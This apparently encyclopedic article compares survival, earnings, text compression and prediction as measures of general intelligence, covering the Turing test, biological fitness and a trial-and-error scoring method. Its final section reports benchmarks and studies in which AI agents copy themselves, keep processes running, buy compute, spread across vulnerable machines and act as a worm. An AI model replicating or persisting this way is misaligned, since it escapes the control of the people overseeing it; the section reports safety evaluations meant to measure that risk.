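# Reproduction, economic output, compression and prediction as measures of general intelligence in AI

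## What a measure of general intelligence has to do

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the capacity to do well across many different tasks and settings, including new ones. Human-level AI is a system at least as capable as people across the range of things people do. Neither definition includes a unit of measurement, so anyone who wants to say how intelligent a system is, or whether it has reached the human level, has to choose something to measure, and researchers have chosen very different things.

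The lack of an agreed measure of general intelligence drew public attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. No generally accepted test existed. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney noted that such claims leave open which humans the AI is smarter than, at what, in which environments and with what tools.

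Part of the difficulty is that definitions of AGI set different human standards. *A Definition of AGI* uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any such standard, arguing that people differ too much in schooling, culture and access to tools for "human level" to be a fixed point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that three of the most cited recent definitions are not "three estimates of one quantity". If they count different things, better measurement need not bring them into agreement.

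A criterion is the quantity a proposal uses to measure intelligence. The survival and reproduction criterion is how long a system keeps itself going and how many working copies it makes. The economic output criterion is either the share of paid work a system can do to a professional's standard or the money it makes. The compression criterion is the number of bits a system needs to store a body of human text without loss. The prediction criterion is how much probability a system gave to what came next in a text or in the world.

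One system can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the number of offspring were the measure, yet bacteria would score nothing on a measure of earnings. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes an AI that managed a small San Francisco shop. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. If the AI was a language model, as is usual, the loss did not change its score at predicting text.

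### Language models, agents and bits

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. After "She stirred her tea with a", it might give 1/2 to "spoon", 1/8 to "stick" and small probabilities to thousands of other words. It writes by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment over many steps. It is usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a program for sending payments. A language model can take a prediction test without tools, but running a shop requires an agent.

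Log loss penalizes a predictor based on the probability p it gave to what then happened. The penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is the number of times you have to halve 1 to get p. In the tea example, the penalty is 1 bit for "spoon" and 3 bits for "stick", which had a probability of 1/8. For a word with a probability of 1/1024, it is 10 bits. The penalty is zero if the predictor was certain and correct, and infinite if it gave the event a probability of zero.

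Log loss is useful for two reasons. First, its penalties add up. Three successive words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 receive penalties of 1, 3 and 2 bits, and the total of 6 bits equals the penalty for the whole phrase, whose probability is 1/64. Second, it penalizes overconfidence. If an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% receives a penalty of 1 bit each time. A forecaster who always says 90% receives 0.15 bits when the event happens and 3.32 bits when it does not, an average of about 1.74 bits.

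### The Turing test and its faults

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence, the imitation game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then has to say which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, argue that the Turing test has an advantage over a fixed list of questions, on which a system can do well through memorisation or shortcuts. In the Turing test, a judge may raise any subject and press on any weak answer. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, gave each judge five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and analysed 1,023 games. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang, judges picked it as the human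 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. The result "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey by Legg and Hutter (2007), collected existing criticisms of the Turing test. One is that the test gives only a pass or a fail. In 2007 every system failed an unrestricted version, so the result gave developers no guidance, and a test that current models pass gives them none either. The percentage of games won is no better as a measure of intelligence above 50%, where it shows only how much more convincingly human a machine seems than a real person.

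The result also depends on who judges and under what rules. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, won 45% of its games when the undergraduates judged and 65% when the online workers did. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36%. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the person; participants needed more than five minutes to decide. Temtsin used an older model, GPT-4, so the lack of a time limit may not explain the whole difference. People can also fail the test. In one competition, a judge decided that a human contestant was a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

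The most damaging fault of the Turing test is that it measures likeness to people. Legg and Hutter note that a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass. Jones and Bergen's records support this. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system playing without a persona, won 21%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges were not guessing at random, and its low score shows that they were not, but its near-tie with GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with treating the score as a measure of intelligence.

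A test of human-level intelligence can make two kinds of error. One is a false pass, where the test scores a system as human-level when it is not. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a system, a gigantic table of ready-made answers that holds up its end of any conversation by looking up each reply. The other is a false fail, where a system has reached human level but scores below it. The Turing test could do this to a brilliant machine that is bad at impersonation. Block's table is a problem for every test that looks only at outward behaviour, which includes survival, earnings, compression and prediction as well as the Turing test.

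*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces six common criticisms of the test, including that it encourages deception and is a poor benchmark, largely to a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. This may well defend Turing's 1950 paper, but it is a weaker defense of the five-minute version researchers now use, in which scores vary with the prompt and the panel of judges. Jones and Bergen themselves leave open whether the test measures general intelligence, and say that at its core it measures whether a machine can substitute for a person without being noticed.

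### Twelve properties of a good test

Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Hutter went on to list the properties that a better test should have. They rated eleven proposals on each of twelve properties as "yes", "debatable", "no" or "unknown". The ratings for three of the proposals were these:

| Property | What it requires | Turing test | Text compression | Universal intelligence |
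|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | captures intelligence, not a part of it or something related | debatable | debatable | yes |
| Informative | gives a number or set of numbers, ideally on an absolute scale | no | yes | yes |
| Wide range | covers very low to superhuman intelligence | no | yes | yes |
| General | applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm | no | debatable | yes |
| Dynamic | takes direct account of learning over time | debatable | no | yes |
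| Unbiased | favours no culture or species | no | debatable | yes |
| Fundamental | needs no revision as technology changes | no | debatable | yes |
| Formal | has a precise, ideally mathematical, definition | no | yes | yes |
| Objective | does not rest on judges' opinions | no | yes | yes |
| Fully defined | leaves no part unspecified | debatable | yes | yes |
| Universal | does not centre on human beings | no | debatable | yes |
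| Practical | runs quickly and automatically | debatable | yes | no |

Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* proposes the compression ratio on a standard body of text as an objective replacement for Turing's judges. The test received six yeses, five debatables and one no, which was for dynamic testing. Legg and Hutter doubted its validity because nobody had shown that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. They added that a young child knows a lot about getting around in the world, but that little of this knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia. The "no" fits their wider complaint that tests in which the subject never acts are too limited, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". The mark is slightly harsh, since many compressors adjust their predictions as they work through a file.

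Legg and Hutter proposed universal intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. They scored it "yes" on eleven criteria and "no" only on practicality, because nobody can compute it. These scores deserve some suspicion because Legg and Hutter were rating their own proposal, and they concede that some of the scores are debatable.

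ARC-AGI-3 shows why some of these requirements matter in practice. The benchmark, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning state from one request to the next. A fully defined test has to specify beforehand whether it is testing the model alone or the model plus its software. ARC-AGI-3 is also the third benchmark in its series, and ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "as frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them". Revising a benchmark as models improve is sensible, but the property "fundamental" rules out a measure that needs such revision.

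None of the survey's eleven rows covers survival or earnings. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a more recent comparison, examines six definitions, including adaptation to an environment and predictive ability, but none based on earnings. Under Legg and Hutter's rules, survival and earnings would get nearly the reverse of compression's marks. Either test would be dynamic, because a system that has to stay alive or turn a profit acts in a changing world, but neither would be quick. Earnings would also do badly on "fundamental" because, as Johnson told Information Age, what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

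### Validity, cost and proxies

Three questions are the most useful for comparing survival, earnings, compression and prediction. What does a system have to do to raise its score? How long does it take to get one score, and how much does it cost? Which systems would the criterion wrongly pass or fail?

The first and last of these depend on validity, the degree to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists check validity in people by seeing whether a test agrees with other signs of intelligence and whether it predicts outcomes such as later success at school. IQ tests do well on that check because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so testing a few abilities gives information about the rest. The psychologist Charles Spearman named this correlation the g-factor.

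The same correlation need not hold in machines. Legg and Hutter note that an IQ test assumes its subject is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, which is a safe assumption for people but not for computers. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes pocket calculators as superhuman and narrow. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales concluded in Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Anyone who proposes a single criterion assumes, contrary to Walsh, that doing well on it requires, or at least reliably accompanies, doing well at most other things.

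When a quantity is hard to measure, people often use a proxy, which is an easier measurement that they expect to move with it. Armies with thousands of recruits to assess have used written tests instead of interviews with a psychologist, accepting lower accuracy because the tests are easier to give. Suppose a year-long trial would show that 20 out of 100 AI systems are human-level, and a one-hour test passes 22 of the 100, including 16 of those 20 and 6 of the other 80. The one-hour test saves about a year but produces 6 false passes and 4 false fails. Whether the time saved justifies those errors depends on how much harm a false pass does, and on whether the error rate stays the same once developers know which test decides. If they tune the next hundred systems to the one-hour test, more may pass it even though the year-long trial would still show that only 20 are human-level.

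## Survival and reproduction as a measure of intelligence

The main argument for using survival and reproduction as the criterion for intelligence is that natural selection produced human intelligence. Heritable traits spread when the organisms that carry them leave more surviving offspring than their rivals, and over millions of years this process turned small-brained mammals into people. No other proposed measure is tied to a process that has already produced general intelligence in living things. Selection did this even though brains use a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its resting energy, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), a philosophical paper that questions the value of general intelligence. An organ that uses this much energy tends to shrink over the generations unless it improves survival or reproduction enough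 to make up for it.

Survival and reproduction can also be measured without judges. A well-chosen persona doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, but a persona has no effect on a physical threat to survival such as a drought. The criterion doesn't use people as its standard either, so it applies to anything that can persist and multiply, and it can measure intelligence above the human level.

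Intelligence can help an organism survive and reproduce, but so can a thick shell, a huge clutch of eggs or a tolerance for radiation, so success at either does not show that an organism is intelligent. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, for example, survives radiation, drying out and a vacuum without reasoning. Nor does intelligence guarantee reproduction, since Isaac Newton had no children. How far these cases weaken the criterion depends on what counts as success, which biologists define in several ways.

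### Descendants, growth rate and persistence

Fitness is the expected contribution of a type of organism to later generations in a given environment. Because it is an expected value, it excludes luck, so a tree that lightning destroys before it sets seed may have been as fit as its neighbour. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the quantities biologists have used to measure fitness. The three relevant here are how many descendants an individual leaves, how fast its type multiplies, and how long its line lasts.

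If an organism gives birth at rate b and dies at rate d, its expected number of offspring in a lifetime, W, is b/d, and its growth rate per unit of time, r, is b − d. In Smith and colleagues' example, b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, so W is 2 and r is 0.1. If both rates double, W is still 2, because the organism breeds twice as fast but lives half as long, while r rises to 0.2. After 50 units of time, the slow type has multiplied about 148-fold and the fast type about 22,000-fold, even though W is the same for both.

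Growth and persistence can favour opposite strategies. Smith and colleagues model a plant whose seeds either germinate this year or wait in the soil, where 95% of them survive to the next year. One year in twenty is a drought, and seeds that germinate in a drought leave no offspring. In empty ground, long-run growth is fastest when about 80% of seeds germinate each year. But a plant type with that germination rate keeps only 19% of its seeds through a drought, a loss that can wipe it out while it is still rare. The chance of lasting at least 20 generations is highest at a much lower germination rate. Which type is fitter therefore depends on whether fitness means growth or persistence, even though the environment is the same and neither type is more intelligent.

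Even biologists who agree to measure relative growth can rank the same organisms differently. The usual experiment grows a mutant microbe in one flask with its ancestor and tracks their proportions. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare two common ways of scoring the result, per growth cycle (one round of feeding) and per generation of the ancestor. Suppose mutant A grows 20-fold while its ancestor grows 7.4-fold, and in another flask mutant B grows 181-fold while the ancestor grows 55-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 3 and 2 for the first flask, and 5.2 and 4 for the second. The score per cycle is the mutant's logarithm minus the ancestor's, which is 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B ranks higher. The score per generation divides that difference by the ancestor's logarithm, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so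 A ranks higher. Fink and Manhart show that such reversals occur in simulations based on real yeast mutants. They also cite tests in which a strain's growth rate alone was not enough to predict how it would do against a competitor.

### How long one score takes

If one type leaves 1% more offspring per generation than another, the ratio of their numbers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The ratio grows tenfold in n generations, where 1.01ⁿ = 10, so n = ln 10 / ln 1.01, or about 231.

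For bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, the 231 generations needed for a tenfold shift take a little over three days. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (2023) estimates an average human generation of 26.9 years from patterns of mutation in whole genomes, so the same shift takes people about 6,200 years. With a larger advantage of 10% per generation, the shift takes only 24 generations, which is eight hours for the bacteria and about 650 years for people.

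A complete takeover takes even longer. In a simple model that Smith and colleagues describe, if a single mutant with advantage s eventually replaces a population of N, the takeover lasts 2(ln(sN) + 0.577)/s generations on average. For a 1% advantage and a population of one million, that is about 1,960 generations, or 27 days for the bacteria and about 53,000 years at the human generation length.

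A single mutant with a small advantage usually dies out by chance. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that it escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2s, where s is the size of its advantage, so a mutant with a 1% advantage dies out about 98 times in 100. A test that started with one copy would therefore nearly always fail the better type wrongly. Starting 100 independent copies raises the chance that at least one line establishes itself to about 87%, so a fair score needs many copies or many repeats, as well as time. This is manageable for microbes, because biologists can use short DNA tags to track large numbers of mutants competing in a single flask. For anything that reproduces slowly, the criterion is close to useless as a practical test.

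### Lineages that have outlasted humans

Persistence takes the longest to measure of the three scores, and humans have so far done badly on it. Klotz proposes it as a yardstick because it applies equally to every species and does not favor technology or culture, which humans happen to be good at. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Several organisms without general intelligence have lasted far longer: horseshoe crabs for over 450 million years (about 1,500 times as long), sharks for over 400 million, and cyanobacteria, the microbes that put oxygen into the atmosphere, for about 2.7 to 3.5 billion.

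Klotz's second line of evidence is mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species disappeared. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and live in burrows or water. Mammals survived with modest brains, which grew larger afterwards as they moved into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range was the trait most consistently associated with survival. Palaeontologists' lists of such traits do not include intelligence.

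A further objection, which Klotz calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of its own species. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent agriculture and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons, a threat that less intelligent species such as horseshoe crabs cannot create.

Klotz uses these facts to argue for caution about building artificial general intelligence, and does not propose persistence as a test of intelligence. The facts count against such a test, because scoring intelligence by length of survival would rank horseshoe crabs far above people, which would give the crabs a false pass and people a false fail.

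The comparison is partly unfair to humans. It sets one species against whole groups. "Sharks" covers hundreds of species, most of them much younger than 400 million years, and cyanobacteria are an even larger group. Every living species descends from an unbroken line of ancestors as old as life, so the age of a lineage depends on where one starts to count. Klotz concedes another bias, that the old lineages we can see are the ones that did not die out. Countless brainless lineages have died out. Humans are also still alive, so 300,000 years is only a minimum for how long the species will last.

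Humans also look very different on the other readings of fitness. They have spread to every continent and grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. If a wide range protects a group from mass extinction, humans have that protection largely because they could invent clothing, shelter and farming for places where their bodies alone would not have coped. However, growing from 300,000 people to eight billion in 70,000 years requires an average increase of only about 0.4% per generation, far slower than bacteria can multiply.

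Klotz considers the strongest objection to be that intelligence might prevent an extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid, which no other species could do. Klotz replies that no intelligent species has yet saved itself this way, and that people have so far been quicker to create such dangers than to control them. Both points are fair, and a few more years of observation would not settle either.

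### Do larger brains help animals survive?

People and cyanobacteria differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of intelligence. Comparisons among similar animals are more informative, with brain size relative to body size as a rough proxy for intelligence. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol et al., 2007) compared death rates across 224 bird species and found that adults of species with relatively large brains die at lower rates. According to Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007), cockatoos weigh about as much as some grouse but have brains several times larger, and 6 to 12% of them die each year, compared with half of all spruce grouse in an average year. After five years, 59% of adults would still be alive at a 10% annual death rate, compared with only 3% at a 50% rate. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias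 and Podlaszczuk, 2017) later found, across 384 species, that birds with relatively larger brains also tend to have longer maximum lifespans.

These are correlations, and the bird researchers said they had no unambiguous proof that the birds survive by changing their behaviour. W also depends on reproduction as well as adult survival, so a grouse that dies young can still replace itself if it lays enough eggs.

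In primates, larger brains can go with better survival but slower reproduction. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) starts from earlier comparisons in which an increase of one standard deviation in relative brain size went with a delay of 0.6 standard deviations in first breeding, a fall of 0.5 in the yearly birth rate, and a rise of only 0.2 in maximum lifespan. The largest-brained primates can barely increase their numbers even in ideal conditions. Across 18 wild primate species, however, Song and van Schaik found that the young of larger-brained species are more likely to live to breeding age, a benefit the earlier accounting had left out. They attribute this to parents protecting and feeding their offspring for longer, though they allow that slow-living species may keep their young alive for reasons that have little to do with brains. If they are right, a large brain can raise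 the number of offspring who survive while lowering the population's growth rate, so whether it counts as an advantage depends on which of the two is measured.

Mammal extinctions provide evidence against Klotz's claim that intelligence does not help in a crisis. Many large mammals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, as the climate fluctuated and human hunters spread. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione et al., 2022) compared 50 of the extinct species with 291 living ones. For a given body size, the living species had brains 53% larger on average when the analysis allowed for differences between the main mammal groups, and 14% larger when it allowed for the full family tree. Body size was still the most important factor in extinction, and adding brain size improved the model's fit only modestly. This wave of extinctions was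 also much smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs, so it is evidence against only part of Klotz's case.

The survival benefit of a large brain may since have reversed. The University of Texas at Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* reports Eric Abelson's finding that over the past 40 million years, a doubling of brain size considerably lowered the odds of extinction for most carnivores, though not for the largest ones. But among mammals alive today, Abelson found that species with bigger brains are more likely to be endangered. Klotz cites a similar result and its likely cause. Large-brained species have long pregnancies, wean late and have small litters, so they recover slowly once people start killing them or clearing their habitat.

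Competitors also affect a survival score. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found that over the past four million years, large carnivores in East Africa died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew and as vegetation changed. If the brain growth contributed to the extinctions, the carnivores' fitness fell without any loss of intelligence. A survival score therefore means little without a description of the environment and the competitors, and it is most informative about intelligence when the competitors are alike in other respects. Experimenters can meet that condition more easily with software than with primates, and some have begun to test whether AI agents can copy and support themselves.

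### The Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, try to apply the logic of natural selection without waiting for evolution to happen. They imagine the members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer the same critical question. Each individual that answers wrongly vanishes, and a single right answer saves the species. The score, X, is the number of individuals that vanish before the first right answer, so a lower X means more intelligence.

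The Survival Game generalizes from a species answering a question to any system attempting any task. The system keeps trying until it finds a correct solution, and X is the number of failures before that. Repeating this over many tasks shows how often the system fails zero, one, ten or a thousand times before it succeeds.

Counting the failures before a success captures a difference that ordinary accuracy misses. Two image classifiers might both label 90% of pictures correctly at the first attempt. When they are wrong, the first nearly always gets the label right on its second guess, while the second ranks the correct label 800th, so only the first can recover from its mistakes. When someone can check each attempt, as with a computer program that has to pass a set of tests, the number of failures roughly indicates how much work the task will take.

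Zhan and colleagues sort systems into three levels by how quickly long runs of failure become rare. They compare the results with a power law, in which the probability of x failures is proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 2, 20 failures are a quarter as likely as 10; if α is 3, they are an eighth as likely.

| Level | Exponent α | Mean number of failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 2 or below | infinite | infinite |
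| Capable | above 2, up to 3 | finite | infinite |
| Autonomous | above 3 | finite | finite |

The boundaries come from the sums that define the mean and the variance. The mean is the sum of each x multiplied by its probability. When α = 2, the terms are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their total grows without limit. For any larger α, the total is finite. The variance, which measures how widely the counts spread around the mean, uses x² in place of x, so it is finite only when α is above 3. On this account, a system at the Limited level is little better than a monkey typing at random until it produces Shakespeare, while one at the Autonomous level can reliably find answers by itself with a tolerable amount of trial and error.

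Zhan and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple linear classifier scored as Limited, a basic neural network scored as Capable, and a convolutional network, whose design suits images, approached Autonomous. This is the expected order, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the exponent measures something real.

Models did worse on harder tasks. Leading models for matching images to descriptions had exponents of about 1.7 or below, and recommendation systems fell below 1. The language models, which had up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were Limited at answering factual questions and at continuing articles in nine languages, but came close to Capable in coding. In mathematics, they did better on competition problems than on primary-school sums. Zhan and colleagues conclude from this that current models "can hardly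 perform basic addition and subtraction".

### What the Survival Game counts

In these experiments, each model scored every possible answer once. Zhan and colleagues sorted the answers from highest to lowest score, and X was the number of answers ranked above a reference answer chosen in advance. Because the order was fixed before the first attempt, the models could not use one failure to choose the next attempt, as a learner can in real trial and error.

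For longer texts, the model saw a question and the first part of a human answer, and the failure count X was the number of words it ranked above the next word the human had written. This procedure tests prediction and does not require the model to stay alive, find resources or reproduce. It differs from log loss mainly in using the word's rank instead of its probability, and Zhan and colleagues describe the usual training loss of language models as roughly the logarithm of the failure count.

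It also makes the results on sums less surprising. The answer to a primary-school problem was a bare number, which the model apparently had to rank highly without writing out any working. For the competition problems, the reference was a full written solution, and the model was given all the steps up to the word it was predicting. That can easily be the simpler task, even though the mathematics is harder.

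A reference answer is seldom the only correct one. In the sentence about stirring tea, the model ranked "spoon" first and "stick" second. If the human author wrote "stick", the model gets one failure, even though "spoon" was also a good answer. Zhan and colleagues know that their counts are too high for this reason. They argue that the power law's exponent is still right if the number of failures before the reference answer is a fixed multiple of the number before any correct answer, because multiplying every count by the same number doesn't change the exponent. They have not verified that the multiple is fixed, and the tea example is an exception, since no multiple of zero failures is one. The multiple is also unlikely to be the same for sums, which have one right answer, as for sentences, which may have fifty good endings.

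The infinite means are also a problem because these tasks have finitely many answers. MNIST has ten digits, so no system can fail more than nine times on one image. The same limit applies to MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions each have ten options and on which the models scored as Limited. Someone who guessed blindly, without repeating an option, would fail 4.5 times on average. Zhan and colleagues accept that real tasks have finitely many answers, and they treat a count of failures as infinite once it approaches the number of possible answers. But the exponent does not measure how close a system is to that number. If a model chooses from 150,000 words, a realistic vocabulary, its misses could follow a power law with an exponent of 1.7, well inside the Limited level. When its first guess was wrong, its second would be right almost half the time, and it would fail about 57 times on average, compared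 with about 75,000 for blind search.

The game also does not determine which tasks make up general intelligence. A pocket calculator never fails at arithmetic, so it would be Autonomous at that task. Zhan and colleagues sensibly require an artificial general intelligence to be Autonomous in at least every basic human task, but someone still has to list those tasks. They acknowledge that people may fall short of Autonomous in some tasks but report no human scores, so it is unclear whether a person would pass the test.

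### The projection of 10²⁶ parameters

Larger models had higher exponents, and Zhan and colleagues used this to estimate how large a model would have to be to reach the Autonomous level. They plotted the exponent against the number of parameters for the Qwen2.5 family of models on logarithmic scales, drew a straight line through the points and extended it until the exponent reached 3. This happened at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and at 10²⁶ for general text from the internet. The chips needed just to hold a model with 10²⁶ parameters would cost 40 million times the market value of Apple. If affordable model size started at one trillion parameters and doubled every 18 months, it would reach the required size in about 30 years for coding and mathematics and 70 years for general text.

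The models used to fit the line had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, a range of about two orders of magnitude. The projection for general text extends fifteen orders of magnitude further. Zhan and colleagues call their straight line optimistic because in several tasks the points had already begun to bend below it, which would make the required size even larger. The line is pessimistic in another way, because it accounts only for adding parameters and leaves out what a model can gain by reasoning at length before it answers, using tools or checking its own work.

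Zhan and colleagues offer a theory of why the wait should be so long. In many human tasks, a small change in the question requires a completely different answer. For example, one detail of a suspect's conduct can turn manslaughter into murder. Sandpiles are similarly sensitive. One more grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche, and the sizes of the avalanches follow a power law. The models' failures also follow a power law, which Zhan and colleagues take as a sign that the models memorise answers and search outwards from them without understanding the task. Their observation about human tasks is good, but their inference from the power law is weak, because power laws arise in many unrelated ways. Word frequencies in ordinary text also follow one, and most of the language tests were about ranking words.

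That calculation used prices from February 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games test trial and error much more directly than ranking the next word of a web page does, because an agent has to find out what works by trying things. The score is not an exponent, and it does not show that the straight-line extrapolation was wrong about Qwen2.5. But no company could have loaded a model with 10²⁶ parameters or bought the hardware for one, so a system did not need that many to become good at trial and error, whatever an exponent of 3 marks.

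## Tests of whether AI agents can copy and support themselves

Reproduction for an AI agent has to mean more than duplicating files, because copying a file takes no skill and the copy does nothing until a machine runs it. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of self-replication as the creation of a separate, running copy that works as well as the original. The copy needs a processor, memory and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. An agent that uses a language model also needs the model's weights, the learned values of its parameters, which can fill more than a hundred gigabytes.

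An AI agent meets the survival and reproduction criterion if it can set up a second working copy of itself, keep running after people stop maintaining it, and earn at least what it costs to run.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. The last of these is close to the definition of general intelligence, and an agent that did all three in unfamiliar surroundings would be hard to dismiss as a narrow program. General ability also seems to help with copying. Raizada and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable models got further through the steps of replication.

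### Scores for copying and persisting

SOCK is a benchmark of five short tasks that an agent attempts inside containers, which are isolated software environments on one computer. The agent must duplicate its own code, start a new process, leave a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and place a copy of its code in a neighbouring container. Eight models attempted the five tasks and passed 26 of the 40 model-task pairs, or 65%. Each model also received an R-score from 0 to 100, which combines success with speed, stealth, efficient use of computing resources, and ratings of reasoning, tool use and error recovery.

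| Model | Tasks passed (of 5) | R-score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 52.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 52.76 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5 | 45.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 34.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 34.81 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32.52 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 7.58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but came last overall. Raizada and colleagues explain that the R-score measures "replication efficiency, not general intelligence". They say the model was slow and used too many resources on two tasks. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores (the fifth root of their product), so one very low score lowers it sharply. For example, scores of 50, 50, 50, 50 and 1 have an ordinary average of about 40 but a geometric mean of about 23.

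The table's row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks wrong. It lists two passes on the five tasks and a score of 52.76, but under the published formula a model that fails three tasks can score at most about 51, even with the maximum partial credit for each failure.

An agent can also pass much of SOCK without reproducing. Two of the tasks accept a harmless program in place of the agent, and the copying tasks require copying only the agent's code, not the model's weights. A copied GPT-5 agent would still have to send requests to GPT-5 on OpenAI's servers. Raizada and colleagues define levels of replication and persistence from 0 to 5, but their tasks stop at level 2. The researchers left out earning money to buy computing power, although they consider it central to the higher levels of persistence.

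RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers more of the process. Its 20 evaluations include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. All the tasks were simplified versions of the real ones.

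A model's average success rate on separate tasks overstates how often it would complete the whole sequence. If replication takes four stages and a model has an independent 60% chance of completing each, it completes all four 13% of the time.

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling models to spread along a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers and checking whether the copies worked. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within a year the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Neither company releases the weights of those models, so the agents were presumably installing some other model's weights, which is not reproduction on a strict reading of the definition.

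In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests included a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. The researchers released it on a simulated network of eight devices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

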